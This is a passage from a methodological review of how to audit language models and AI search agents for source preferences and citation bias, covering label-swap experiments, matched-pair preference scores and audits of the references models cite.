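In 139 cases, the stated preference pointed in the same direction as the revealed one but was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, leaned towards younger people's versions of the facts but chose older people when asked who was more credible. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have got the direction wrong in about one case in five.

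The extra strength is not surprising, because without the two tables the model has only the names to base its answer on. Khan and colleagues found the same difference. When they asked GPT-4.1-Mini to rank political news outlets by name, the preference percentages had a standard deviation of 29 points, about the highest possible, compared with 18 when it chose between articles. The direction sometimes changed here too. The model favoured outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles.

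Direct questions also made the models look more alike. In the data from Schuster and colleagues, agreement between the 13 models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for revealed preferences and 0.77 for stated ones. In many of the cases that flipped, one model's choices had differed from the others'. A survey of stated preferences can therefore miss the unusual models that auditors most need to find. It is still useful for deciding which sources to test and for checking that a model recognises them.

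### When the label changes the question

A source label can change how far a model agrees with a text, as well as how credible it finds the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with a supposed author, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model. This gave 192,000 ratings (4,800 × 10 × 4).

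When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of a writer model and a rater model. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement for all four raters. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6 percent. On international relations, its agreement dropped 24 percent, compared with 14 percent for xAI's Grok 2 and under 3 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini.

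In some cases, the models seem to have rated how well a view fitted its author instead of how good the argument was. Their written reasons suggest this rather than a general distrust of Chinese authors, which would also explain these figures. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when it was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 cut its rating of a statement for universal health care from 95 percent to 0 when the author was described as American, because the proposal did not match the American system. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its answer, but the pattern fits the rest of the data. On the war in Gaza, for instance, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from Chinese authors and slightly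 less with those from Americans.

The same thing could happen in a test of academic and practitioner sources. If the auditor puts a journal's name on a manager's story about four people who quit, the model may reject it because journals don't publish such stories. A table of regression results could look just as odd under a trade magazine's name. A fair label swap needs material that either source could have published, such as a plain summary of what happened when firms dropped a rule. This restricts the test to content that both kinds of source publish, and leaves out much of what makes practitioners' writing valuable. Including a version with no source named, as Germani and Spitale did, also shows whether one label raises the rating or the other lowers it.

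### When style reveals the source

Some sources are recognisable without a label. Laurito and colleagues tested whether models prefer items described by another model to items described by humans. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write competing ones. A model then saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend.

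A model might prefer the machine-written version because it is better written, so the researchers used human choices as the baseline. The table shows how often each group chose the item with GPT-4's description.

| Item | Human choices | Model choices |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss, but the human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and not from real shoppers or scholars. With descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the gap for films was only one percentage point, at 57 percent for people and 56 percent for models. The content was also less equal for films than for products, because the writing model received a list of features taken from the human description of each product but only the title and year of each film.

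Even a reliable gap would not establish its cause. The models may respond to something that marks the text as machine-written, or they may prefer a tidy structure and confident tone, which people can also produce. For papers, preferring that style may even be reasonable. In *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) called the result for papers inconclusive, partly because an abstract's style is a sample of how the paper itself is written.

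Explicit labels can help show whether models favour machine-written text for its source or its style. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four models agreed slightly less with a statement when told that a language model had written it, by at most 0.9 percent compared with no author. If models favoured machine-written text because of its source, the label should have raised their ratings. This result points towards style, although the two studies used different models and tasks. A direct test would put true and false authorship labels on the same human and machine texts. The same design would suit academic writing, since a bias towards jargon could favour journal articles even with every name removed.

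### What forced choices and invented sources leave out

A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. If two texts are almost equally good, a slight preference for one name is enough to determine the choice. Khan and colleagues set their models to give the most probable answer every time, so a model that favoured one name by 51 to 49 would pick it in every comparison and score 100 percent. Their percentages show how often a name determines the choice, but a real difference in quality might easily outweigh the name's effect. SP measures the size of that effect, so it is the better measure where the probabilities are available.

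A forced choice also rules out answers that a careful adviser might give, such as citing both sources or saying that the evidence cannot settle the question. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible reply to most of their conflicts. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20 percent or less, while the other four gave it between 30 and 59 percent when no sources were shown. The source preferences persisted, and 11 models ranked the four kinds of source as before, so the ranking does not depend on forcing a choice. But for some models, a forced choice hides how often they would decline to take sides. The tests also did not allow step-by-step reasoning or written answers, either of which could change the result.

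Using invented sources excludes what a model has learned about particular names. This is useful for studying types of source, but a ranking of types may not hold for real sources. Schuster and colleagues found that models generally rank newspapers above individuals, but they cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Their newspaper names were American in style and all their prompts were in English, so the ranking may differ in other languages. Because they made both versions of each fact equally plausible, their scores don't measure whether a model would favor a government agency over a blogger if the agency's claim were absurd.

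None of these experiments compared academic with practitioner sources on advice, and none included a model released in 2026. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. An auditor can still run the same test on a new model with a few hundred prompts. But the test gives the model two or three prepared texts, whereas a real search returns dozens that differ in content. A source name that decides the choice between equivalent texts may matter much less in a real search, or it may matter more.

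## Measuring source preference in real searches

When an agent runs its own search, researchers have to work out whether it picked a page because of its source or because the page was better.

### Why a selection rate misleads

The obvious measure is the selection rate, which is the number of a source's items the agent picks divided by the number it sees. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The pages the agents cited tended to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole. This could be a preference for well-known names, but popular sites may also have better pages, or the search engine may list them first.

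The error can be large. In an invented example, an agent sees 100 hotel pages from each of two sites. It picks half of the pages that meet every requirement and a tenth of the rest, whichever site they come from. On the first site, 80 pages meet every requirement, so the agent picks 40 of those and 2 others, a rate of 42 percent. On the second site, only 20 pages do, so it picks 10 of those and 8 others, a rate of 18 percent. The two rates differ by 24 points even though the agent has no source preference.

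Position can distort the rate just as badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in random order in two rows of four. They estimated that a product Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column instead, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. A fixed correction for position would therefore not work for every model, or even for one model over time.

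Simple citation counts also depend on what the search engine returns. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

### Matching the items and rotating the list

Song and colleagues measured source preference while controlling for quality and position. They ran 12 agent models on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly papers. The models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, but none of the leading models of late 2026. All used the same search service, which removes differences between search engines, but the results may not carry over to products that use their own search engines.

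The agent turns each request into a query and receives up to ten results. It can then select every result worth showing to the user or search again. It sees only a title, a short extract and a web address for each result, and cannot open the page. A result's source is its site's domain, such as booking.com.

A separate language model judges which of the user's requirements each result meets. For products, the requirements came with the dataset and covered the type of product, its features and any price limit. For hotels and papers, a language model extracted them from the request and people reviewed them. The judge reads each result's title and extract, with all web addresses and source names removed. On a sample of 850 results, it agreed with human annotators on 85 to 89 percent of the requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

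Two results from different sources form a matched pair if they appear in the same list and meet exactly the same requirements. A hotel with a pool but no parking doesn't match one with parking but no pool, even if both meet the same number of requirements.

The researchers then show the agent the list once for every item in it, moving each item along one place each time. A list of three results needs three runs:

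| Run | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

To compare A with B in first place, they look at runs 1 and 3. If the agent picks A in run 1 but does not pick B in run 3, A wins. If it picks both or neither, A and B tie. They repeat this for every place in the list.

*BiasBusters* (2025) had already used this kind of rotation for models that choose among interchangeable software tools. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that averaging over all the rotations cancels position bias exactly if each position adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability. Real agents may not meet this condition. For example, an agent that never picks anything below fifth place will produce only ties there, which pulls the measured preference towards zero. Rotation also keeps most neighbours together. In the table, B comes directly after A in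 two of the three runs, and A never comes directly after B, so any effect of appearing next to a particular source remains.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The simple percentage of wins that Khan and colleagues used would be misleading here, because in real searches one source may mostly meet weak rivals and another strong ones. Song and colleagues therefore use a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors who have not all faced the same opponents. It gives each source a rating, β, and their version has an extra parameter, ν, for how common ties are. When sources i and j meet, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in proportion to these quantities:

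- only i's item picked: exp(βᵢ)
- only j's item picked: exp(βⱼ)
- a tie: ν × exp((βᵢ + βⱼ) / 2)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The researchers find the ratings and the value of ν that best fit the observed comparisons, then shift the ratings so that they average zero. Sources with fewer than 15 matched pairs share a single rating.

The preference score, τ, is the probability that a source wins against an average source minus the probability that it loses:

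τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β / 2)).

Take a source with a rating of 0.4 and a tie parameter of 1. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the score is

τ = 0.49 / (1.49 + 1 + 1.22) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. The agent would pick only this source's item in 40 percent of comparisons and only the average source's item in 27 percent, and the remaining 33 percent would be ties. With a tie parameter of 4, the same rating would give a score of only 7 points. Auditors should therefore compare models by their scores and not by their ratings.

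A single rating cannot describe a source that does well against one rival and badly against another. The ratings capture the general pattern of results between pairs of sources but miss some of the detail. The correlation between the observed results and those the ratings imply ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the model and domain.

GPT-5.6-Luna's 1,340 usable shopping requests produced 105,532 comparisons, or about 79 per request. Comparisons from one request share the same list, so treating them as independent would make the ratings look far more certain than they are. The researchers therefore resampled whole requests 10,000 times, drawing them at random with repeats allowed and refitting the ratings each time. The middle 95 percent of the results for each rating gives its confidence interval.

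After correcting for testing many sources at once, they label a source preferred if its rating is significantly above zero, dispreferred if it is significantly below, and neutral otherwise. "Neutral" means there is too little evidence of a preference, so the model may still favor or disfavor a neutral source. Most sources were neutral, including 197 of the 209 accommodation sources rated for GPT-5.6-Luna.

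### What the agents preferred

The main results cover the four most frequent sources in each domain, which together supplied about a quarter of that domain's search results. Of the 144 combinations of 12 sources and 12 models, 110 showed a significant preference for or against the source. The median score was +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the models.

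| Domain | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Shopping | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Shopping | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Shopping | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Accommodation | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Accommodation | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Accommodation | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Accommodation | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Scholarly | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
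| Scholarly | ScienceDirect | −1 | +18 |
| Scholarly | OpenReview | +1 | +29 |
| Scholarly | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The models largely agreed. Of these sources, only Amazon and eBay were significantly preferred by one model and significantly avoided by another, and GPT-5.4-nano avoided both. If one agent passes over a seller or publisher, others will therefore often do the same.

Song and colleagues call it an inversion when an agent picks only the worse of two items, the one that meets one fewer requirement. The median inversion rate was 68 percent (the "about two-thirds" mentioned earlier) when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source. It was 2 percent when the sources were swapped and 19 percent when both were neutral.

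These inversion rates may overstate the effect, because the researchers labelled the sources and counted the inversions in the same runs. If an agent picks an item for its own merits, that choice can raise the source's rating and then count again as an inversion. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this reuse of data as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Double dipping is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 68 against 2, especially for sources that appear in hundreds of requests. An auditor can avoid it by labelling the sources on half of the requests and counting inversions on the other half.

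### Whether the matched items are equally good

A more serious doubt is that items meeting the same listed requirements may not be equal. Stuart (2010) explains in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* that matching assumes no relevant differences remain once the observed traits are the same. Matching on observed traits also reduces hidden differences related to them, but leaving out an important trait can cause a large bias.

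The extracted hotel requirements left out some important traits because the language model was instructed to drop subjective ones such as "quiet" or "clean place". If a traveller asks for a quiet, clean hotel in Madrid, the judge may check only that the hotel is in Madrid. The agent still reads the full request, so it may have good reason to favour one listing over another.

The scholarly searches have a similar gap, because their listed requirements never specified that the answer must be a paper. The instructions for extracting requirements excluded "is a paper" on the assumption that every answer would be one. But the search covered the open web, so a blog post on Medium could meet the same listed requirements as a paper on arXiv. An agent that picked the paper would be doing what the user asked, but the method would record this as a preference for arXiv. The low scores for Medium are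 therefore weak evidence that agents undervalue practitioners' writing. Similarly, an agent looking for a room may avoid Facebook because a Facebook page is often a poor place to book one.

Comparisons between sites of the same kind are more convincing. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. These results are harder to explain by an unlisted difference between the sites, though their listings could still differ in detail or in how much of the page the extract shows.

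The researchers also found that sources whose items met more of the requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for scholarly search. Agents may have learned to treat a source's name as a sign of quality, and the researchers' training experiments with invented shops show that this can happen. But sources that do better on the listed requirements may also do better on unlisted ones, in which case the agents are partly responding to real quality. The matched comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

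### Hiding and swapping the names

Song and colleagues therefore changed the names while keeping the items fixed. In the first experiment, they showed 11 of the models (all but Gemini, which cost too much) the same result lists with the web addresses removed and source names in the text replaced by "the website". They then restored the addresses, and finally the source names too.

Restoring everything raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80 percent of this increase in the gap. These changes are much smaller than the median scores of +15 and −18 for the most frequent sources. Much of the preference therefore probably does not depend on a visible name, although the two sets of figures cover different sources.

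The preference that remains with the names hidden could reflect real differences in quality, but the agent may also recognise the source from its style. One masked eBay listing still had the site's usual format, including the item's condition, the quantity available and a long item number. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. That model is stronger than the shopping agents, and the researchers had asked it to identify the writer, so the agents may not recognise sources this way while they search. An auditor could check by asking the agent to guess the source of each masked listing. If it often guesses correctly, the scores with names hidden still include some source preference.

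The second experiment avoids this problem by swapping labels. The researchers matched each item from a preferred source with one from a dispreferred source, masked the names in the text and swapped only the web addresses. The agent had to choose one item from each pair. Every text appeared under both addresses and in both positions, so its quality or style could not favour either address.

The effect in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, the agents chose an item when it carried the preferred source's address. An effect of 20 points means they chose the preferred address 60 percent of the time.

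| Domain | Smallest effect | Median | Largest effect | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19 | 40 | 65 | 12 of 12 |
| Accommodation | 3 | 12 | 24 | 9 of 12 |
| Scholarly | 9 | 14 | 21 | 12 of 12 |

This is strong evidence that the address itself affects the choice, which the matched comparison alone could not establish. It also avoids the circularity in the inversion rates, because the expected effect of a meaningless address is zero however the researchers chose the sources. But the size of the effect does not generalize to ordinary searches, because this was a forced choice and in ordinary searches the agent can pick several items or none.

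The matched comparison covers real results and free choices, so it is closer to what users and sellers experience, but its score combines the effects of name, style and unmeasured quality. In scholarly search, for example, arXiv's scores were high while the effect of swapping addresses was modest. Agents may have favoured arXiv partly because it holds papers, although the difference between free and forced choices could also explain some of the gap.

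Even if a page's address is proven to affect the agent, the effect isn't necessarily a fault. The agent can rightly infer from a facebook.com address that a page probably doesn't sell the product, so swapping addresses between two general retailers would be a better test of unfair treatment than swapping them between a retailer and a social network.

### Applying the method to management advice

An auditor could use the same design to test whether an agent favours academic over practitioner sources on staff turnover. The auditor would need to label sources by type as well as by domain, and to set requirements beyond the topic. These might be that a page deals with small firms, describes a change that a manager could make and reports what happened afterwards. Without these, a journal abstract and a manager's account could count as a match even though the firm's owner would find one far more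 useful. Stuart advises researchers to match without using the outcomes, so the auditor should settle the requirements before seeing what the agent picked.

The method also works only on result lists that contain both kinds of source. If a search returns ten journal articles and no practitioners' accounts, the auditor has no pairs to compare and cannot calculate a preference score from it. The auditor should report how many requests this affects, because in those cases the agent had no practitioner source to choose.

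## Auditing the references and links that models give

Matched comparisons require the list of results that a model chose from, which most commercial products do not reveal. An outside auditor often has only the finished answer and the sources it names. These are easy to collect in large numbers, but they don't show which sources the system retrieved and did not cite.

Links from systems that search the web and references that models write from memory need separate audits, because sources are included or left out for different reasons. A system that searches mostly links to pages it has just retrieved, so a source may be missing because the search engine never returned it. A model without search may leave out a source because it could not reproduce the title, and some of the works it names do not exist.

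### From answers to a count of sources

An audit should start with questions that people actually ask. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used conversations from Search Arena, where users put a question to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, drew on the same collection, but only 432 of its 11,185 distinct English questions suited their study of politics and health in the United States. The collection had no usable questions about the environment, so they took 280 from the logs of a climate chatbot. An auditor studying staff turnover would probably face a similar shortage. Writing new questions is risky because the wording can affect which sources a model cites. For example, asking "what does the evidence say" can lead a model to cite journal articles.

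The auditor then collects the answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected them through the products' ordinary web pages because earlier research had found that programming interfaces can give different responses.

Each link then has to lead to an identifiable source. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, expanded shortened links, reduced each to its web domain and looked the domain up in a database of rated news outlets. Some links fail at this stage. Amani and colleagues sort cited links into valid, unverifiable, hallucinated and dead, and found hallucinated links in search-based answers too.

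An audit's results also depend on whether it counts citation markers or distinct documents. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a GPT-5.4 agent put a median of 29 citation markers in each answer, but these pointed to only six different documents. An auditor who counts markers gives the most weight to whichever document the answer cites most often.

Classifying sources is usually the weakest step. Yang identified government and educational sites by the endings of their addresses, news sites from a compiled list, and academic journals and repositories by hand. He also hand-sorted the 200 most cited domains into types such as social media and encyclopedias. These methods left 60.1 percent of the citations unclassified.

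### What search systems cite

Three large audits give the main figures.

| Audit | Questions | Systems | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | About 24,000 user conversations, March to May 2025 | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | Between providers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 queries, mostly from search trends | Six AI search engines | Google and Bing |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 user questions on politics, health and the environment | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Between providers |

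Yang collected 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. News sites received 9 percent of them and social media 10 percent. The other types he could identify, including academic, government and encyclopedic sites, together received about 21 percent.

The pooled figures mostly reflect Perplexity's models, which wrote about 43 percent of the answers but supplied 70 percent of the citations. News made up 19 percent of OpenAI's citations and about 8 percent of Google's and Perplexity's. Weighting the three providers equally would raise the overall news share from 9 percent to 12 percent.

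Outlets with mostly Democratic audiences received 15 to 26 percent of each provider's news citations, and those with mostly Republican audiences received about 1 percent or less. Yang had no record of the articles each system retrieved, so this difference could reflect the search results, the models' choices or both. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets was significantly associated with which answer users preferred.

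*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with the first page of Google and Bing. The AI systems gave 4.3 links per answer on average, against 10.3 for the traditional engines. Of all the domains in the study, 37 percent appeared only in AI answers. Many answers had no links, including 82 percent of Grok's and 38 percent of Gemini's. An audit that looks only at citations leaves these answers out, so it should report how many there were.

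The study gives no overall shares for academic or government sites. Wikipedia received about a third of citations to domains covered by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check, but the service covers only 9 to 29 percent of the domains each engine cited. The queries also leaned towards entertainment, social topics and sport, so the results may not apply to business advice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most AI systems cite less popular websites than traditional search engines do. Amani and colleagues found that AI systems cite websites that are more popular than those in their search results. Both can be true because Zhang and colleagues compared the citations with Google's and Bing's results, while Amani and colleagues compared them with the results the AI systems themselves received. An AI system's own queries may return obscure pages, from which it then picks the better-known ones.

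The two kinds of baseline also matter for concentration, which these audits measure with the Gini index:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to domain i, U is the number of domains and x̄ is the average number of citations per domain. The index is 0 when all domains get equally many citations and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues found values of 0.76 to 0.86 for AI systems, below Google's 0.87 and Bing's 0.89. For news alone, Minici and colleagues found 0.61 to 0.78 for three models, compared with 0.61 for Google News.

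A long tail of rarely cited domains also raises the index, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that the top outlets receive a larger share of citations. In Yang's data, Perplexity had a higher index for news than Google, although its 20 most cited outlets received a smaller share of the citations.

Allaham and Diakopoulos give the most detail on types of source, but only for the 25 most cited domains, which received 23.8 percent of all citations. The result depends heavily on their decision to count PubMed and PubMed Central as government sites because a US agency runs them, although PubMed indexes research papers and PubMed Central hosts them. The table shows the shares recalculated from their domain counts.

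| Type of source | With their labels | With both PubMed sites as academic |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 33% | 18% |
| Academic | 17% | 32% |
| Encyclopedias | 17% | 17% |
| International organizations | 15% | 15% |
| Social media | 9% | 9% |
| News | 5% | 5% |
| Health information | 4% | 4% |

Their text gives the academic share as 14.6 percent, but the counts for the domains they label as research publishers or platforms add up to 17. Reclassifying two domains nearly doubles the academic share and drops government from the largest category to the second largest.

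These percentages don't describe the citations as a whole. The academic sites in the top 25, including both PubMed sites, received 7.7 percent of all citations. The academic share must be at least about that, and could be much higher if many journals outside the top 25 each received a few citations.

### Pages consulted and pages cited

A system usually retrieves more pages than it cites. The agent in *CITECHOICE* retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, the share of search results cited ranged from 1.7 to 34.0 percent across platforms.

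In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. They also examined how the cited pages differed from the rest. ChatGPT cited 43.8 percent of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th. A statistical model using rank alone explained 26.8 percent of the choice, by a standard measure of fit. Adding every measured feature of the pages and their match to the question raised this to only 32.5 percent.

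The type of page still made a difference among pages of the same rank. The odds of citing a brand's own page were 1.71 times those for otherwise similar pages, while the odds for a Reddit thread were 0.30 times. A count of citations would therefore understate how much Reddit material the model retrieved. This matters for an audit of practitioner sources because forums are one place where managers describe what happened in their own firms. Neither citation counts nor retrieval counts can show whether the uncited threads influenced the answers.

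*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) defines an attribution gap as the number of relevant websites a system visited minus the number it cited. A gap of zero can have causes other than complete attribution. GPT-4o's gap was close to zero, apparently because its logs listed only the pages it cited. Gemini often had no gap because it had visited no websites. An auditor who relies on a product's logs should first check that they are complete. Auditors can avoid this problem by giving the model a search tool they control, but the results may not apply to the commercial product.

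### References recalled from memory

When a model recalls references from memory, there is no list of retrieved pages, so researchers often compare its choices with those of human authors. Liu and colleagues did this in the gap-filling test described earlier, which covered 63,944 passages from 1,746 papers and 132,913 cited works. For each missing sentence, the model saw the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. It had to write a replacement sentence and name the works. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

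The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.2. All were well behind the leading models of late 2026.

To compare popularity, the researchers calculated a ratio for each paper and took the geometric mean:

R = exp[(1/n) Σ ln(mᵢ / hᵢ)].

Here mᵢ and hᵢ are the citation counts of the works that the model and the human authors cited in paper i, and n is the number of papers. The logarithms stop a few extremely famous works from dominating the result. This formula gave the figures of 1.3 to 4.5 reported earlier for the models' preference for highly cited work. These figures compare citations made for the same purpose.

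An automated judge labelled the purpose of each citation as supporting (the cited work backs the paper's claims or methods), contrasting (it is a rival or conflicting work) or mentioning (it is background). The preference for famous works was strongest in supporting citations. It was much weaker in contrasting citations, where two models chose less-cited works than the humans did, with ratios of 0.88 for Qwen and 0.78 for Claude. But the models' choices were most dated in contrasting citations, at 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans'.

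The models also wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations, which disagree with earlier work, at 10.7 to 17.2 percent compared with the humans' 19 percent. Five of the six models wrote a larger share of supporting citations than the humans, up to 41 percent compared with 21. In one example, the human authors had cited a study to argue that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged in such models. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the time. When it was supporting, they wrote a contrasting one only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of the time.

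The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on only 73 percent of a 90-sentence sample, so the exact percentages need correcting for its errors. The direction of the difference is more certain because, on 77 pairs of sentences, the annotators' majority vote labelled 26 percent of the human sentences as contrasting, compared with 18 percent of GPT-5.1's replacements.

Live web search did not raise GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations, which stayed at about 10 percent on a sample where a third of the humans' citations were contrasting. The researchers report no popularity ratio for this test, so search might still reduce the model's preference for famous papers.

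This result on popularity agrees with earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that models' references broadly follow human patterns but favour highly cited works and small teams more than human references do.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, from March 2026, collected 69,557 references by asking ten models for sources in four academic fields. The confirmed references had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields. A much larger share of them were also free to read than of published work in general.

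The prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, which weakens the comparison of citation counts as evidence that models favour famous work. A person following those instructions would also name papers cited well above the field's median. Liu and colleagues' comparison with human choices in the same papers is better evidence. The instructions explain less of the share of references that are free to read, although influential papers may be easier to find for free.

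### References that drop out

Researchers must find a record of a work before they can look up its citation count. They leave out references they cannot match to a record, which can distort the result if models reproduce famous titles more accurately than obscure ones.

In a hypothetical example, a model and a group of human authors each choose famous papers with 500 citations half the time and obscure papers with 50 citations the other half. All the humans' references match a record, but the model gets the title right for 90 percent of the famous papers and 30 percent of the obscure ones. Of every 100 references the model attempts, 45 famous and 15 obscure ones match, so famous papers make up 75 percent of those the researchers analyse. This raises the geometric mean of the model's citation counts from 158 to 281. The model therefore appears to prefer papers cited 1.8 times as often as those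 the humans chose, even though both chose the same mix.

The losses in real data are large enough for this to matter. Liu and colleagues matched 86.7 percent of the human references but only 39.5 to 81.9 percent of the models'. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 unmatched titles from each of two models.

| What the unmatched title was | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
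| A real work with a correct title that the matching missed | 21% | 3% |
| A real work with a garbled title | 51% | 24% |
| An invented work | 28% | 73% |

Leaving out an invented work loses no information about popularity, because the work has no citation count, but the auditor should still report how often models invent works. The analysis does lose information when it drops a real work with a garbled title, because that work has a citation count. If the samples are typical, real works that dropped out made up about 21 percent of all GPT-5.1's references and 16 percent of Claude's.

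Liu and colleagues checked for distortion by repeating the analysis on the 12,556 passages where the humans and all six models had at least one matched reference. The preference for famous works remained, with ratios of 3.7 to 4.7 for supporting citations in four of the models. The differences between models therefore can't be due only to their matched references coming from different passages. But the analysis still leaves out each model's unmatched references within those passages, so the distortion in the invented example remains possible.

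Other evidence suggests that dropout does not fully explain the apparent bias. If it did, the models that lost the most references should look the most biased. In Liu and colleagues' data, however, DeepSeek had both the highest match rate and the highest popularity ratio. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the two models with the fewest unconfirmed references had the highest median citation counts. Those two also gave at most about half as many references as the others, so they may have named only works they could recall well, which would favour famous papers before any matching.

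Auditors can bound the effect of unconfirmed references by assuming that none of them has any citations. For GPT-5-mini, 11.4 percent of references were unconfirmed, and the rest had a median of 1,036 citations. Under this assumption, the overall median would fall only to the 44th percentile of the confirmed references, which is probably still far above the field medians. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with 56.8 percent unconfirmed, the median would fall to zero, so auditors cannot establish the model's preference from the confirmed references alone.

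A looser matching rule can recover some of the missing works. The audit scored each match from 0 to 100 and confirmed references that scored at least 80. A check of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 found that 71 were real. Also accepting scores in that range cuts Haiku 4.5's share of unconfirmed references from 56.8 to 22.8 percent. A "hallucination rate" can therefore depend as much on the matching rule as on the model.

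### Academic and practitioner sources

None of these audits measures whether models favour academic over practitioner sources. The closest result is from an audit by Li and Sinnamon (2024), summarised by Yang, in which over 1,000 answers to 48 questions of public interest cited mainly American commercial and news sites and very little academic or government material. Allaham and Diakopoulos found much more academic and government material among their top 25 domains, but they asked newer systems different questions, and the top 25 may not represent the rest.

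A source classed as "commercial" or "non-academic" is not necessarily written by a practitioner. A trade association, a software vendor and a manager's blog can all have .com addresses, and the vendor may have no experience of running a small firm. An .edu address can lead to a journal article, a course page or a magazine column by an executive. Yang's category combines government and education sources, so it does not show the share of academic sources.

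Practitioner sources are also likely to be spread across many small sites, which these methods cover worst. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 59 percent of the cited domains received only one citation. Such sites don't make a list of the top 25 or 200, so most practitioners' accounts probably go unclassified.

Some pages that look like practitioner advice may not have been written by practitioners. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 cited pages through an AI detector, which flagged about 16 percent as machine-written overall and 28 percent for Copilot. Almost all the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited domains. In a test on articles from sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated, the detector missed about 31 percent, so the true share could be higher.

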